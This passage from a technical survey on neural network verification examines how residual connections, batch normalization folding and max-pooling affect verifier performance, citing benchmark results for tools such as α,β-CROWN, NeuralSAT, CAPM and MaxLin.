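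Liao and colleagues measured an average time of two seconds for α,β-CROWN on a residual network of the same size, but this result has the same weakness because that network also misclassified most images. Both results show that an exact verifier can handle a large residual network after training has made nearly all its neurons stable, but they do not show that skip connections made verification easier.

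### Smaller networks, half the problems unsolved

Some much smaller residual networks have been too hard for every verifier tested on them. In their 2023 evaluation of NeuralSAT, Duong and colleagues used two residual CIFAR-10 networks from the 2022 competition, RESNET_A and RESNET_B. These networks have the same architecture, and each has about 11,000 neurons and 72 robustness properties to verify. They also tested three CIFAR-10 networks without skip connections, which have between 17,000 and 62,000 neurons. The time limit was 900 seconds per problem.

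| Verifier | Residual, proved | Residual, counterexamples | Other CIFAR-10, proved | Other CIFAR-10, counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 49 | 23 | 148 | 42 |
| NeuralSAT | 38 | 23 | 144 | 43 |
| MN-BaB | 34 | 23 | 145 | 36 |
| nnenum | – | – | 50 | 18 |
| Unsolved by any tool | 72 of 144 | | 11 of 203 | |

Half of the verification problems on residual networks remained unsolved, including in the 2022 competition, compared with 5% of the problems on other networks. The residual networks have fewer neurons, so size can't explain the gap. Skip connections aren't necessarily the reason either, because the two groups also differ in the properties being verified and in how developers trained the networks. The choice of perturbation radius alone could produce a gap this large.

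The three verifiers that could run the residual networks found the same number of counterexamples but differed in how many properties they proved. NeuralSAT proved 78% of the residual-network properties that α,β-CROWN proved, and 97% of the other properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Both tools use the same library for linear bounds, so the difference probably comes from how they search or from tuning. Duong and colleagues point out that α,β-CROWN's developers set about ten parameters for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT ran with its default settings.

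### Eight blocks in 100 seconds

The competition's larger residual networks first appeared in 2022 and classify images from CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and TinyImageNet (200 classes). The current version keeps two of the original four CIFAR-100 networks and was still in use in 2025 and 2026, according to Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues.

| Network | Residual blocks | Convolutional layers | Linear layers | Images | Limit (s) |
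|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, medium | 8 | 17 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100, large | 8 | 19 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| TinyImageNet, medium | 8 | 17 | 2 | 200 | 100 |

These networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and the large one is almost the same as ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They are much deeper than the digit classifiers of five to nine layers, yet the time limit is only 100 seconds.

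That limit is a poor guide to how long a typical image takes. The proposers removed every image that CROWN, the linear bounding method they had used in training, could prove robust without a search, so the easiest proofs are missing. They kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to catch verifiers that report false proofs. The medium and large CIFAR-100 networks differ in both width and depth, so even separate times for each network would not isolate the effect of either.

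In 2025, α,β-CROWN scored 1,567 points and NeuralSAT 1,430. These totals combine 16 benchmarks, from aircraft controllers to sentence classifiers, so they don't isolate the effect of residual connections or batch normalization on running time.

The lists of entrants show that support for skip connections has spread. Five of the seven tools entered the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025, and ten of the thirteen in 2026. One of the ten, Vibecheck, finished second overall after its developers built it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. nnenum added some support for residual connections in 2026 but did not enter the CIFAR-100 benchmark. SoundnessBench, the set of problems with hidden counterexamples, also gained a residual network that year, so organizers can now check whether tools handle these networks correctly.

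### Removing layers and retraining

When few verifiers supported skip connections, one could change the network instead. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (Shriver, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes R4V, a program that lets the user remove or shrink chosen layers and delete the skip connection from a residual block, leaving only f(x). R4V then retrains the altered network by distillation, as GDVB does. The new network computes a different function, so a proof about it doesn't apply to the original. The new network is meant to be deployed instead if it is accurate enough.

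DroNet, which steers a drone from camera images, has three residual blocks and more than 475,000 neurons. The version of the ERAN verifier that Shriver and colleagues used did not support residual blocks, so they removed two of the three blocks and the layers before them, then deleted the skip connection from the remaining block. ERAN could then analyze all 20 safety properties, taking roughly ten minutes for each. Shriver and colleagues report eight as true and twelve as false. Because ERAN's bounds can be looser than the true range, a "false" result means only that the property was not proved, unless the entire computed range lay outside the permitted one.

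The second DroNet experiment used Planet, an exact verifier that does support residual blocks. On the original network, Planet settled none of the properties within 24 hours. Shriver and colleagues removed the same layers as before but kept the skip connection, and reduced the images from 200 × 200 pixels to 10 × 10. Planet then settled three of the 20 properties. It took 19 minutes to prove one and an average of 12.6 hours to disprove the other two. (The text of the paper gives 16.5 hours, which doesn't match its table.)

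Although the network without a skip connection had 400 times as many input pixels, ERAN analyzed it much faster than Planet analyzed the smaller network. But ERAN computed only one set of bounds, while Planet ran a full search. Neither experiment removed only the skip connections, so the study doesn't show whether they slow verification. A fair test would retrain DroNet with and without skip connections to equal accuracy, then run one exact verifier on both versions.

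### Which layers to remove

Shriver and colleagues' most informative results for depth come from DAVE-2, a steering network without skip connections that Xu and colleagues later used as a seed. Shriver and colleagues used Neurify to check the same ten safety properties on each version of the network.

| Layers removed | Hidden layers left | Neurons | Proved (of 10) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
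| None | 9 | 82,669 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 fully connected | 8 | 81,505 | 8 | 2.1 |
| 2 fully connected | 7 | 81,405 | 10 | 3.6 |
| 2 convolutional | 7 | 77,933 | 6 | not reported |
| 4 convolutional | 5 | 56,621 | 10 | 9.4 |

On the original network, Neurify ran for an average of 5.6 hours per property and returned "unknown" every time. Removing two fully connected layers eliminated 1.5% of the neurons, yet Neurify ran 3.6 times faster and proved all ten properties. The mean squared difference between the new network's steering angles and the original's was 0.003, below the limit of 0.01 that Shriver and colleagues had set.

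The number of neurons can't explain such a large improvement. Depth might explain it, but the two versions with seven hidden layers gave different results. The version with two convolutional layers removed has 3,472 fewer neurons than the one with two fully connected layers removed, but Neurify proved only six of its properties.

The number of connections may explain the difference. With DAVE-2's usual filter sizes, removing the two fully connected layers deletes about 1.9 million of the network's 22 million connections. Removing the last two convolutional layers slightly increases the total, because a larger grid of values then feeds the fully connected layer of 1,164 neurons. That layer mixes all the values it receives, so interval errors can build up along many paths.

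The table supports removing layers to speed up verification, but it does not isolate the effect of depth, because each version is a newly trained network that may satisfy the properties by a different margin. R4V's training also took about 11 hours per network, which is worthwhile only if a developer has many properties to verify.

### Folding batch normalization away

Batch normalization applies four numbers to the input z of each neuron:

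BN(z) = γ·(z − μ)/s + β.

During training, μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of z over the current batch of examples (software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero). The network learns the scale γ and the shift β. After training, μ and s become fixed averages, so all four numbers are constants and batch normalization is a linear function. Because it is linear, Tjeng and colleagues encode it exactly.

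A verifier doesn't even need a separate layer for it. If z = w·h + b and a = γ/s, then

BN(z) = (a·w)·h + a·(b − μ) + β,

which is another weighted sum plus a constant. For example, let z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, with μ = 3, s = 2, γ = 1 and β = 0.5. Then a = 0.5, and the folded neuron computes x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the original sum is 4, which batch normalization turns into (4 − 3)/2 + 0.5 = 1. The folded neuron also gives 1.

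Folding batch normalization saves time but doesn't tighten the bounds, because batch normalization scales each value separately and so creates no second path along which an interval error could arise. For ERAN, Shriver and colleagues converted each batch normalization layer into a fully connected one. This gives the same ranges but can require a huge matrix in which only the diagonal entries are nonzero.

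### Where folding can go wrong

If batch normalization comes after a ReLU, it has to be folded into the next layer instead of the previous one. When the ReLU's input is negative, the ReLU outputs zero and batch normalization turns this into a constant c. If c is negative, no change to the weights before the ReLU can reproduce it, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

Folding batch normalization forwards into a convolution can give wrong values at the edges of images. Many convolutions pad the image with zeros so that the filter can reach the border, and the network adds these zeros after batch normalization. Suppose batch normalization adds the constant c = 2 to each value and the next filter has weights 1, 1 and 1. In the middle of the image, the constants contribute 6, but at an edge where one of the three positions is padding, they contribute only 4. A verifier that adds 6 everywhere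 therefore analyzes a slightly different network. To avoid this, it can use separate constants at the edges or pad with −c/a instead of zero, where a is the batch normalization scale.

In some residual networks, batch normalization is the first step of the residual branch. The verifier must fold it into the branch's next layer, because folding it into the layer that produced the block's input would also change the copy of that input on the skip connection.

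The networks in the competition's traffic-sign benchmark use only 1 and −1 as weights, and folding in the batch normalization scale would turn these into other real numbers. If the next step uses only the sign of BN(z), the verifier can avoid this by comparing z with a threshold. For positive γ, BN(z) is positive exactly when z > μ − βs/γ.

Folding can also change how a computer rounds the result. Ladner and colleagues list differences in evaluation order as one reason a counterexample near the decision boundary may fail when the organizers rerun the network.

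Transformers normally use layer normalization, which calculates the mean and spread from the current input, even after training. A verifier would then have to bound a division whose numerator and denominator both depend on the input. The α,β-CROWN team avoided this in two vision transformers for the competition by using batch normalization, whose constants are fixed after training.

### How normalization moves the zero

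Batch normalization adds no case to split on, but it can change how many neurons are unstable. In the folding example, let x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. The original sum ranges from 0 to 3, so a ReLU applied to it is always active. After batch normalization, the range is −1 to 0.5, so the same ReLU is unstable.

A rough calculation shows how much the learned numbers matter. Suppose that z follows a normal distribution over the data, and that for any one image, the permitted changes move z by up to 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. The ReLU is unstable if this small range includes the point where BN(z) = 0, and that point depends only on the ratio β/γ:

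| β/γ | Share of images for which the neuron is unstable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% |
| 1 or −1 | 4.8% |
| 2 or −2 | 1.1% |

Before training, β is usually 0, so the distribution is centred on zero, which is the worst position for a verifier. Training can then change β. A network without batch normalization could shift the distribution in the same way by adjusting its biases, so normalization affects where training starts and how it proceeds but doesn't change which functions the network can represent.

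Training for provable robustness can control these positions quite precisely. Tjeng and colleagues took a digit classifier trained to be provably robust at a radius of 0.1 and counted its unstable neurons as they increased the radius. The number rose sharply just after the radius passed 0.102. Training had apparently left many neurons with ranges that barely avoided zero at the intended radius. Two other networks, trained by different methods, showed no such jump. In a network with batch normalization, training could easily make this kind of adjustment through β and γ, though Tjeng and colleagues did not test that.

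The traffic-sign benchmark includes two networks with batch normalization and one without, but they are hard to compare because they differ in other ways too. The two with it classify 96.5% and 95.3% of German traffic signs correctly, and the one without it 81.5%. The network without it also uses smaller images, 30 × 30 pixels instead of 64 × 64 or 48 × 48, and arranges its layers differently. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks all use batch normalization, so they can't be used for this comparison.

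None of these results measures how batch normalization changes the running time of an exact verifier. Measuring this would require training the same architecture several times with and without normalization, and recording accuracy and the number of unstable neurons as well as running time. Accuracy matters because normalization often improves training, and a more accurate network may leave a wider margin around each image, which would shorten verification even if the number of unstable neurons stayed the same.

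## Max-pooling layers

Unlike skip connections and batch normalization, max-pooling adds cases for a verifier to split on. A max-pooling layer divides each channel into small windows, usually 2×2, and outputs only the largest value in each, so the next layer has a quarter as many values to process. Before a verifier can replace a 2×2 window with a linear function, it must determine which of the four inputs is largest, so each window has four cases, compared with two for a ReLU.

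The property being verified often adds a maximum to the end of a network, even one without pooling layers. Bunel and colleagues reduce the property to a single output f, which is a maximum if at least one of several inequalities must hold and a minimum if all of them must. A minimum is a maximum with the signs of its inputs and output reversed. For example, robustness against nine wrong classes is a minimum of nine margins.

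### One binary variable per candidate

For a window y = max(x₁, …, xₖ), Bunel and colleagues give a mixed-integer encoding with one binary variable δᵢ for each candidate:

y ≥ xᵢ and y ≤ xᵢ + (u − lᵢ)(1 − δᵢ) for every i,  δ₁ + ⋯ + δₖ = 1.

Here lᵢ is a lower bound on xᵢ, and u is an upper bound on all the candidates. If δ₂ = 1, the two inequalities for x₂ force y = x₂. For every other candidate, the upper limit on y is at least u, so it has no effect. Planet needs no binary variables, because its search can split a window directly into one subproblem per candidate.

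Sometimes one input in a pooling window has a lower bound at least as high as every other input's upper bound. The output y then equals that input, and the layer is linear at that position. More often, the bounds only rule out some of the inputs. For example, with ranges [2, 3], [1, 2.5], [0, 1.5] and [0, 1], the last two inputs can never be the maximum, which leaves one comparison, between the first two.

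One input to a max-pooling window can always be larger than another even when their ranges overlap. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a window compares x + 1 with x/2. Their ranges, [0, 2] and [−0.5, 0.5], overlap, but x/2 − (x + 1) = −x/2 − 1, which is always negative. Linear bounds on this difference prove that x + 1 is the maximum, which interval bounds are too loose to show. Neighbouring neurons in a convolutional layer depend on many of the same pixels, so such windows should be fairly common.

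### Three ReLUs and two more layers

A verifier that supports only ReLUs can still handle pooling, because

max(a, b) = a + max(b − a, 0).

A 2×2 window takes three of these comparisons. The first two find the larger value in each pair and can share a layer, but the third compares their results, so each pooling layer adds two layers of ReLUs. In general, a window with k candidates needs k − 1 ReLUs in about log₂ k layers. Bunel and colleagues used a version of this for Reluplex, which did not support pooling. Their version also passes *a* through a ReLU, after subtracting its lower bound so that the ReLU is always active.

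Three ReLUs have eight combinations of phases, but the maximum can only be one of four inputs. The extra combinations record which value was larger in the pair without the maximum, and this doesn't affect the output.

Pooling usually follows a ReLU layer, so a four-input window can involve seven undecided ReLUs, four before the pooling and three that compute the maximum. Since a ReLU never reverses the order of two values, a verifier can get the same output by pooling first and applying a single ReLU to the maximum, which leaves at most four undecided ReLUs.

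Ostrovsky and colleagues tested CNN-Abs on digit classifiers with max-pooling layers. Rewriting those layers with ReLUs would add 1,230 ReLUs to the 1,680 in network B and 1,254 to the 1,712 in network C. It would also raise the number of hidden layers from 3 to 7 in B and from 4 to 10 in C, so the two networks would differ by three layers instead of one. Marabou alone solved far fewer problems on C than on B.

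Bunel and colleagues nevertheless report better performance after replacing maxima with ReLUs in their own branch-and-bound methods. They give no timings, and they are referring to the maximum over class scores in the property, not to pooling layers inside the network. A network has only one such maximum, at the end, where the extra layers (four for nine wrong classes) can do little to worsen later bounds.

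### A slope of one half

The function max(x, −x), with x between −1 and 1, is a very small pooling window. Its true range is [0, 1], but interval bounds give [−1, 1] because they take the higher of the two inputs' lower bounds and the higher of their upper bounds.

After rewriting, the function is x + max(−2x, 0). (Intervals now do even worse, with [−1, 3], so a verifier should compute them on the original window.) For any slope s between 0 and 1, the ReLU is at least s·(−2x), which gives

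max(x, −x) ≥ x − 2sx = (1 − 2s)x ≥ −|1 − 2s|.

With a slope of s = 0 or s = 1, the lower bound is −1, no better than the interval bound. With s = 1/2 it is 0, which is exact. DeepPoly sets s to either 0 or 1 for each ReLU, so it can't find this bound, but α-CROWN can because it adjusts the slope. A linear program also finds it, because it keeps both y ≥ x and y ≥ −x, and their average is y ≥ 0.

The upper limit needs no adjustment here. The triangle relaxation gives max(−2x, 0) ≤ 1 − x, so max(x, −x) ≤ 1.

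### Upper limits that grow with each comparison

Upper limits are looser when the candidates vary independently. If two inputs a and b each lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, and the triangle relaxation gives max(a, b) ≤ (a + b + 1)/2. At a = b = 1 this allows 1.5, although the maximum can't exceed 1. In a 2×2 window, the third comparison takes two of these inflated values as inputs and allows 2.25. The limit grows by a factor of 1.5 at each of the two added layers. Choosing better slopes doesn't help, because the slope of the triangle's upper edge is fixed.

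The table shows the upper bound that several relaxations place on the maximum of four independent inputs between 0 and 1, when all four are 0 and when all four are 1.

| Relaxation of the window | All inputs 0 | All inputs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum | 0 | 1 |
| CNN-Abs | 0 | 1 |
| DeepPoly | 1 | 1 |
| Planet | 0 | 4 |
| One δ per candidate, allowed to be fractional | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Three ReLUs with triangles | 1.25 | 2.25 |

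DeepPoly bounds the max-pooling output y above by a constant, y ≤ u. Planet's upper bound increases with the sum of each input's distance above its lower bound, so it is exact when all inputs are at their lower bounds and far too high when all are at their upper bounds. The relaxation in CNN-Abs combines several inequalities and is at least as tight as both. On a small example network, Ostrovsky and colleagues used it to obtain an upper bound of 6.5 on the output, compared with 7 from both interval bounds and the best combination of earlier relaxations.

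A verifier can improve the last two rows by adding y ≤ u to either encoding, which caps both columns at 1. In the first column, a window of zeros can still appear to output a value close to 1.

### Changing only the pooling bounds

How much do these differences matter in a whole network? Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured this almost directly. Their method, MaxLin, takes the candidate x with the highest upper bound and uses

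y ≤ u′ + (u − u′)(x − l)/(u − l),

where [l, u] is the range of x and u′ is the second-highest upper bound in the window. (The same inequality is one of those in CNN-Abs.) For the lower limit, MaxLin uses the single candidate whose range has the highest midpoint, so on max(x, −x) it would give −1.

They compared MaxLin with CNN-Cert, an earlier bounding method, and with Ti-Lin. Xiao, Bai and colleagues designed Ti-Lin to enclose the max function in the smallest possible volume (*Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*, 2022). The three methods differed only in how they treated pooling. On a five-layer digit classifier, the average radius that each method could prove was 0.0129 for CNN-Cert, 0.0182 for Ti-Lin and 0.0271 for MaxLin. CNN-Cert and MaxLin both took about eight minutes per image, so changing only the linear bounds on each pooling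 window more than doubled the provable radius without adding time. MaxLin beats Ti-Lin because it minimizes the combined looseness of a ReLU and the pooling after it, instead of the looseness of the pooling alone.

These methods are all inexact. An exact verifier that started from the looser bounds would have to make up the difference by splitting.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues also tested PointNets, which classify three-dimensional objects from a list of points. These networks take a maximum over all the points at once, so more points mean larger pooling windows. The radius was 0.005 throughout.

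| Points | Proved by DeepPoly (%) | Proved by MaxLin (%) | MaxLin, seconds per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 10.6 |
| 32 | 54.9 | 64.6 | 18.1 |
| 64 | 32.6 | 47.7 | 36.6 |
| 128 | 4.6 | 14.8 | 85.9 |
| 256 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 199.9 |

The sharp drop at 128 points is consistent with large windows being hard to bound, but each network was trained separately, and the attacker can also move more points. Both differences probably contribute to the drop, so the table can't show how much of it comes from pooling.

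### CAPM: pooling as a chain of ReLUs

*CAPM* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each max-pooling window as a chain of comparisons. The running maximum starts at zero and is compared with one input at a time. Since the inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, the outcome of the first comparison is always known, which leaves three sequential comparisons for a 2×2 window. Bounding each comparison with a full pass through the network would be slow, so CAPM computes the range of the running maximum directly from the ranges of the inputs.

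CAPM is inexact too. The table compares it with DeepPoly and with PRIMA, which constrains several neurons jointly. Each row covers 100 digit images, and each cell gives the number proved robust and, in parentheses, the average time in seconds. The small and medium networks have three hidden layers and the big one has seven.

| Network and training | Radius | CAPM | DeepPoly | PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
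| Small, normal | 0.03 | 65 (1.1) | 40 (9.5) | 79 (229.8) |
| Small, adversarial | 0.04 | 84 (2.0) | 53 (8.2) | 85 (149.7) |
| Medium, adversarial | 0.04 | 89 (4.6) | 87 (10.9) | 93 (58.8) |
| Big, normal | 0.01 | 73 (338) | 86 (1,493) | 86 (5,560) |

On digits, PRIMA always proves at least as many images but takes much longer. CAPM loses its precision advantage over DeepPoly on the big network, where it proves 13 fewer images. This could be because errors build up along the chains of comparisons, but the big network also differs from most of the others in training and radius, and Bai and colleagues don't examine the cause.

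On CIFAR-10 photographs, by contrast, CAPM proved 87.5% of the images robust on the small network at a radius of 0.0024, while PRIMA proved 26% and DeepPoly 25%. On the large network, PRIMA took 6.5 days for 100 images and DeepPoly took three days. CAPM was 40 times faster than PRIMA and 20 times faster than DeepPoly, so it must have finished in about four hours.

### Exact verifiers on pooled networks

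There is much less evidence about exact verification. Bai and colleagues also compared CAPM with α,β-CROWN on three smaller networks. On the largest, CAPM proved 95 images and α,β-CROWN proved none. But they counted an image as unproved whenever α,β-CROWN needed to branch, because branching took more than 13 GB of graphics memory or more than five minutes per image. The zero therefore reflects only α,β-CROWN's initial bounds. They had also switched it to a mode that treats convolutions as full matrices, as branching required, which could account for a good part of the memory use.

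Xiao, Ma and colleagues compared MaxLin with α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB, letting both of those verifiers run their search. On a CIFAR-10 network with max-pooling, at radii from 0.0007 to 0.0011, MaxLin was up to 96.5 times faster than α,β-CROWN and 14.1 times faster than MN-BaB. It also verified up to 9.1% more images than either. An exact verifier with unlimited time would verify every image that MaxLin can, so the searches must have stopped early. The machine had 48 processor cores. No graphics card is listed, and running without one would put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

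CNN-Abs provides the clearest results from an exact method, on the three digit classifiers. It proved 526 properties, 147 of them without search, using only the linear program that computes the bounds. That program includes the new pooling relaxation, but Ostrovsky and colleagues didn't run CNN-Abs with the older relaxation, so it is unclear how many of its 67 additional answers over plain Marabou came from better pooling bounds and how many from shrinking the network.

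Most solvers easily handle max-pooling in a network as small as CollisionDetection. However, Bunel and colleagues found that the versions of the mixed-integer solvers that only checked whether f could reach zero or less sometimes returned false counterexamples on this network. They attribute these errors to the large constants in the big-M encoding. Minimizing f instead removed the errors.

Software support has been a more basic difficulty. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, trained a small steering network with two pooling layers and tried four verifiers on it through a common interface. Reluplex and BaB rejected the network as unsupported, nnenum stopped with an error, and ERAN returned "unknown" after five seconds. A fifth tool, NNV, computed bounds, but at a radius of 0.01 they allowed the predicted centre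 of the track to be anywhere in the image. Pooling may not be the only cause of these problems, since the network also ends in a tanh function, which many exact verifiers don't support either.

The closest 2026 evidence comes from Troxell and colleagues' opposed-pair problems, in which the correct answer depends on the larger output of each pair. NeuralSAT and Marabou failed on most of them. Current verifiers can therefore still fail on problems that involve a maximum, although these networks were built by hand to be difficult and don't contain ordinary pooling layers.

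### Pooling at the scale of VGG-16

VGG-16, the largest image classifier in the 2026 competition described by Ladner and colleagues, has five max-pooling layers with about 1.5 million windows in total. Rewriting these windows using ReLUs would add 4.6 million ReLUs to the network's existing 13.6 million, and ten layers to its 15 hidden layers.

When only a few pixels can change, most max-pooling windows in VGG-16 have constant inputs, so the largest input in each is already known. After the first two convolutions, a single pixel can affect a 5×5 patch of each channel. The patch touches nine windows in each of 64 channels, so only 576 of the 802,816 windows in the first pooling layer have inputs that can change. If every pixel can change, any window may need a comparison. A VGG-16 result is therefore little evidence about pooling unless the number of pixels allowed to vary is known.

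### Averages and strides

Average pooling and strided convolution are common alternatives that shrink an image without comparisons. Average pooling outputs (a + b + c + d)/4, which is linear, so a verifier can fold it into the next layer as it does with batch normalization. A strided convolution moves its filter two or more pixels at a time, so it computes fewer outputs. CNN-A and the Base, Wide and Deep networks all use strides, which is one reason so many published running times come from networks without pooling.

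Both alternatives remove the three comparisons and two extra layers per window, so verification should be faster. This is hard to test because the type of pooling also affects robustness. If one input of a 2×2 window changes by 1, the average changes by 1/4 but the maximum can change by 1. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* used different perturbation radii for the MNIST networks with average and max-pooling, so we can't tell from their running times how much of the difference is due to pooling.

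These studies also do not measure any loss of accuracy from replacing max-pooling. Bai and colleagues came close to a useful comparison by adding max-pooling to standard benchmark networks and adjusting the strides to keep the number of parameters similar, but they verified only the pooled versions. Ostrovsky and colleagues trained only pooled networks. A developer who replaces max-pooling has to retrain the network, perhaps by distillation as in R4V, and should check its accuracy before relying on a faster proof.
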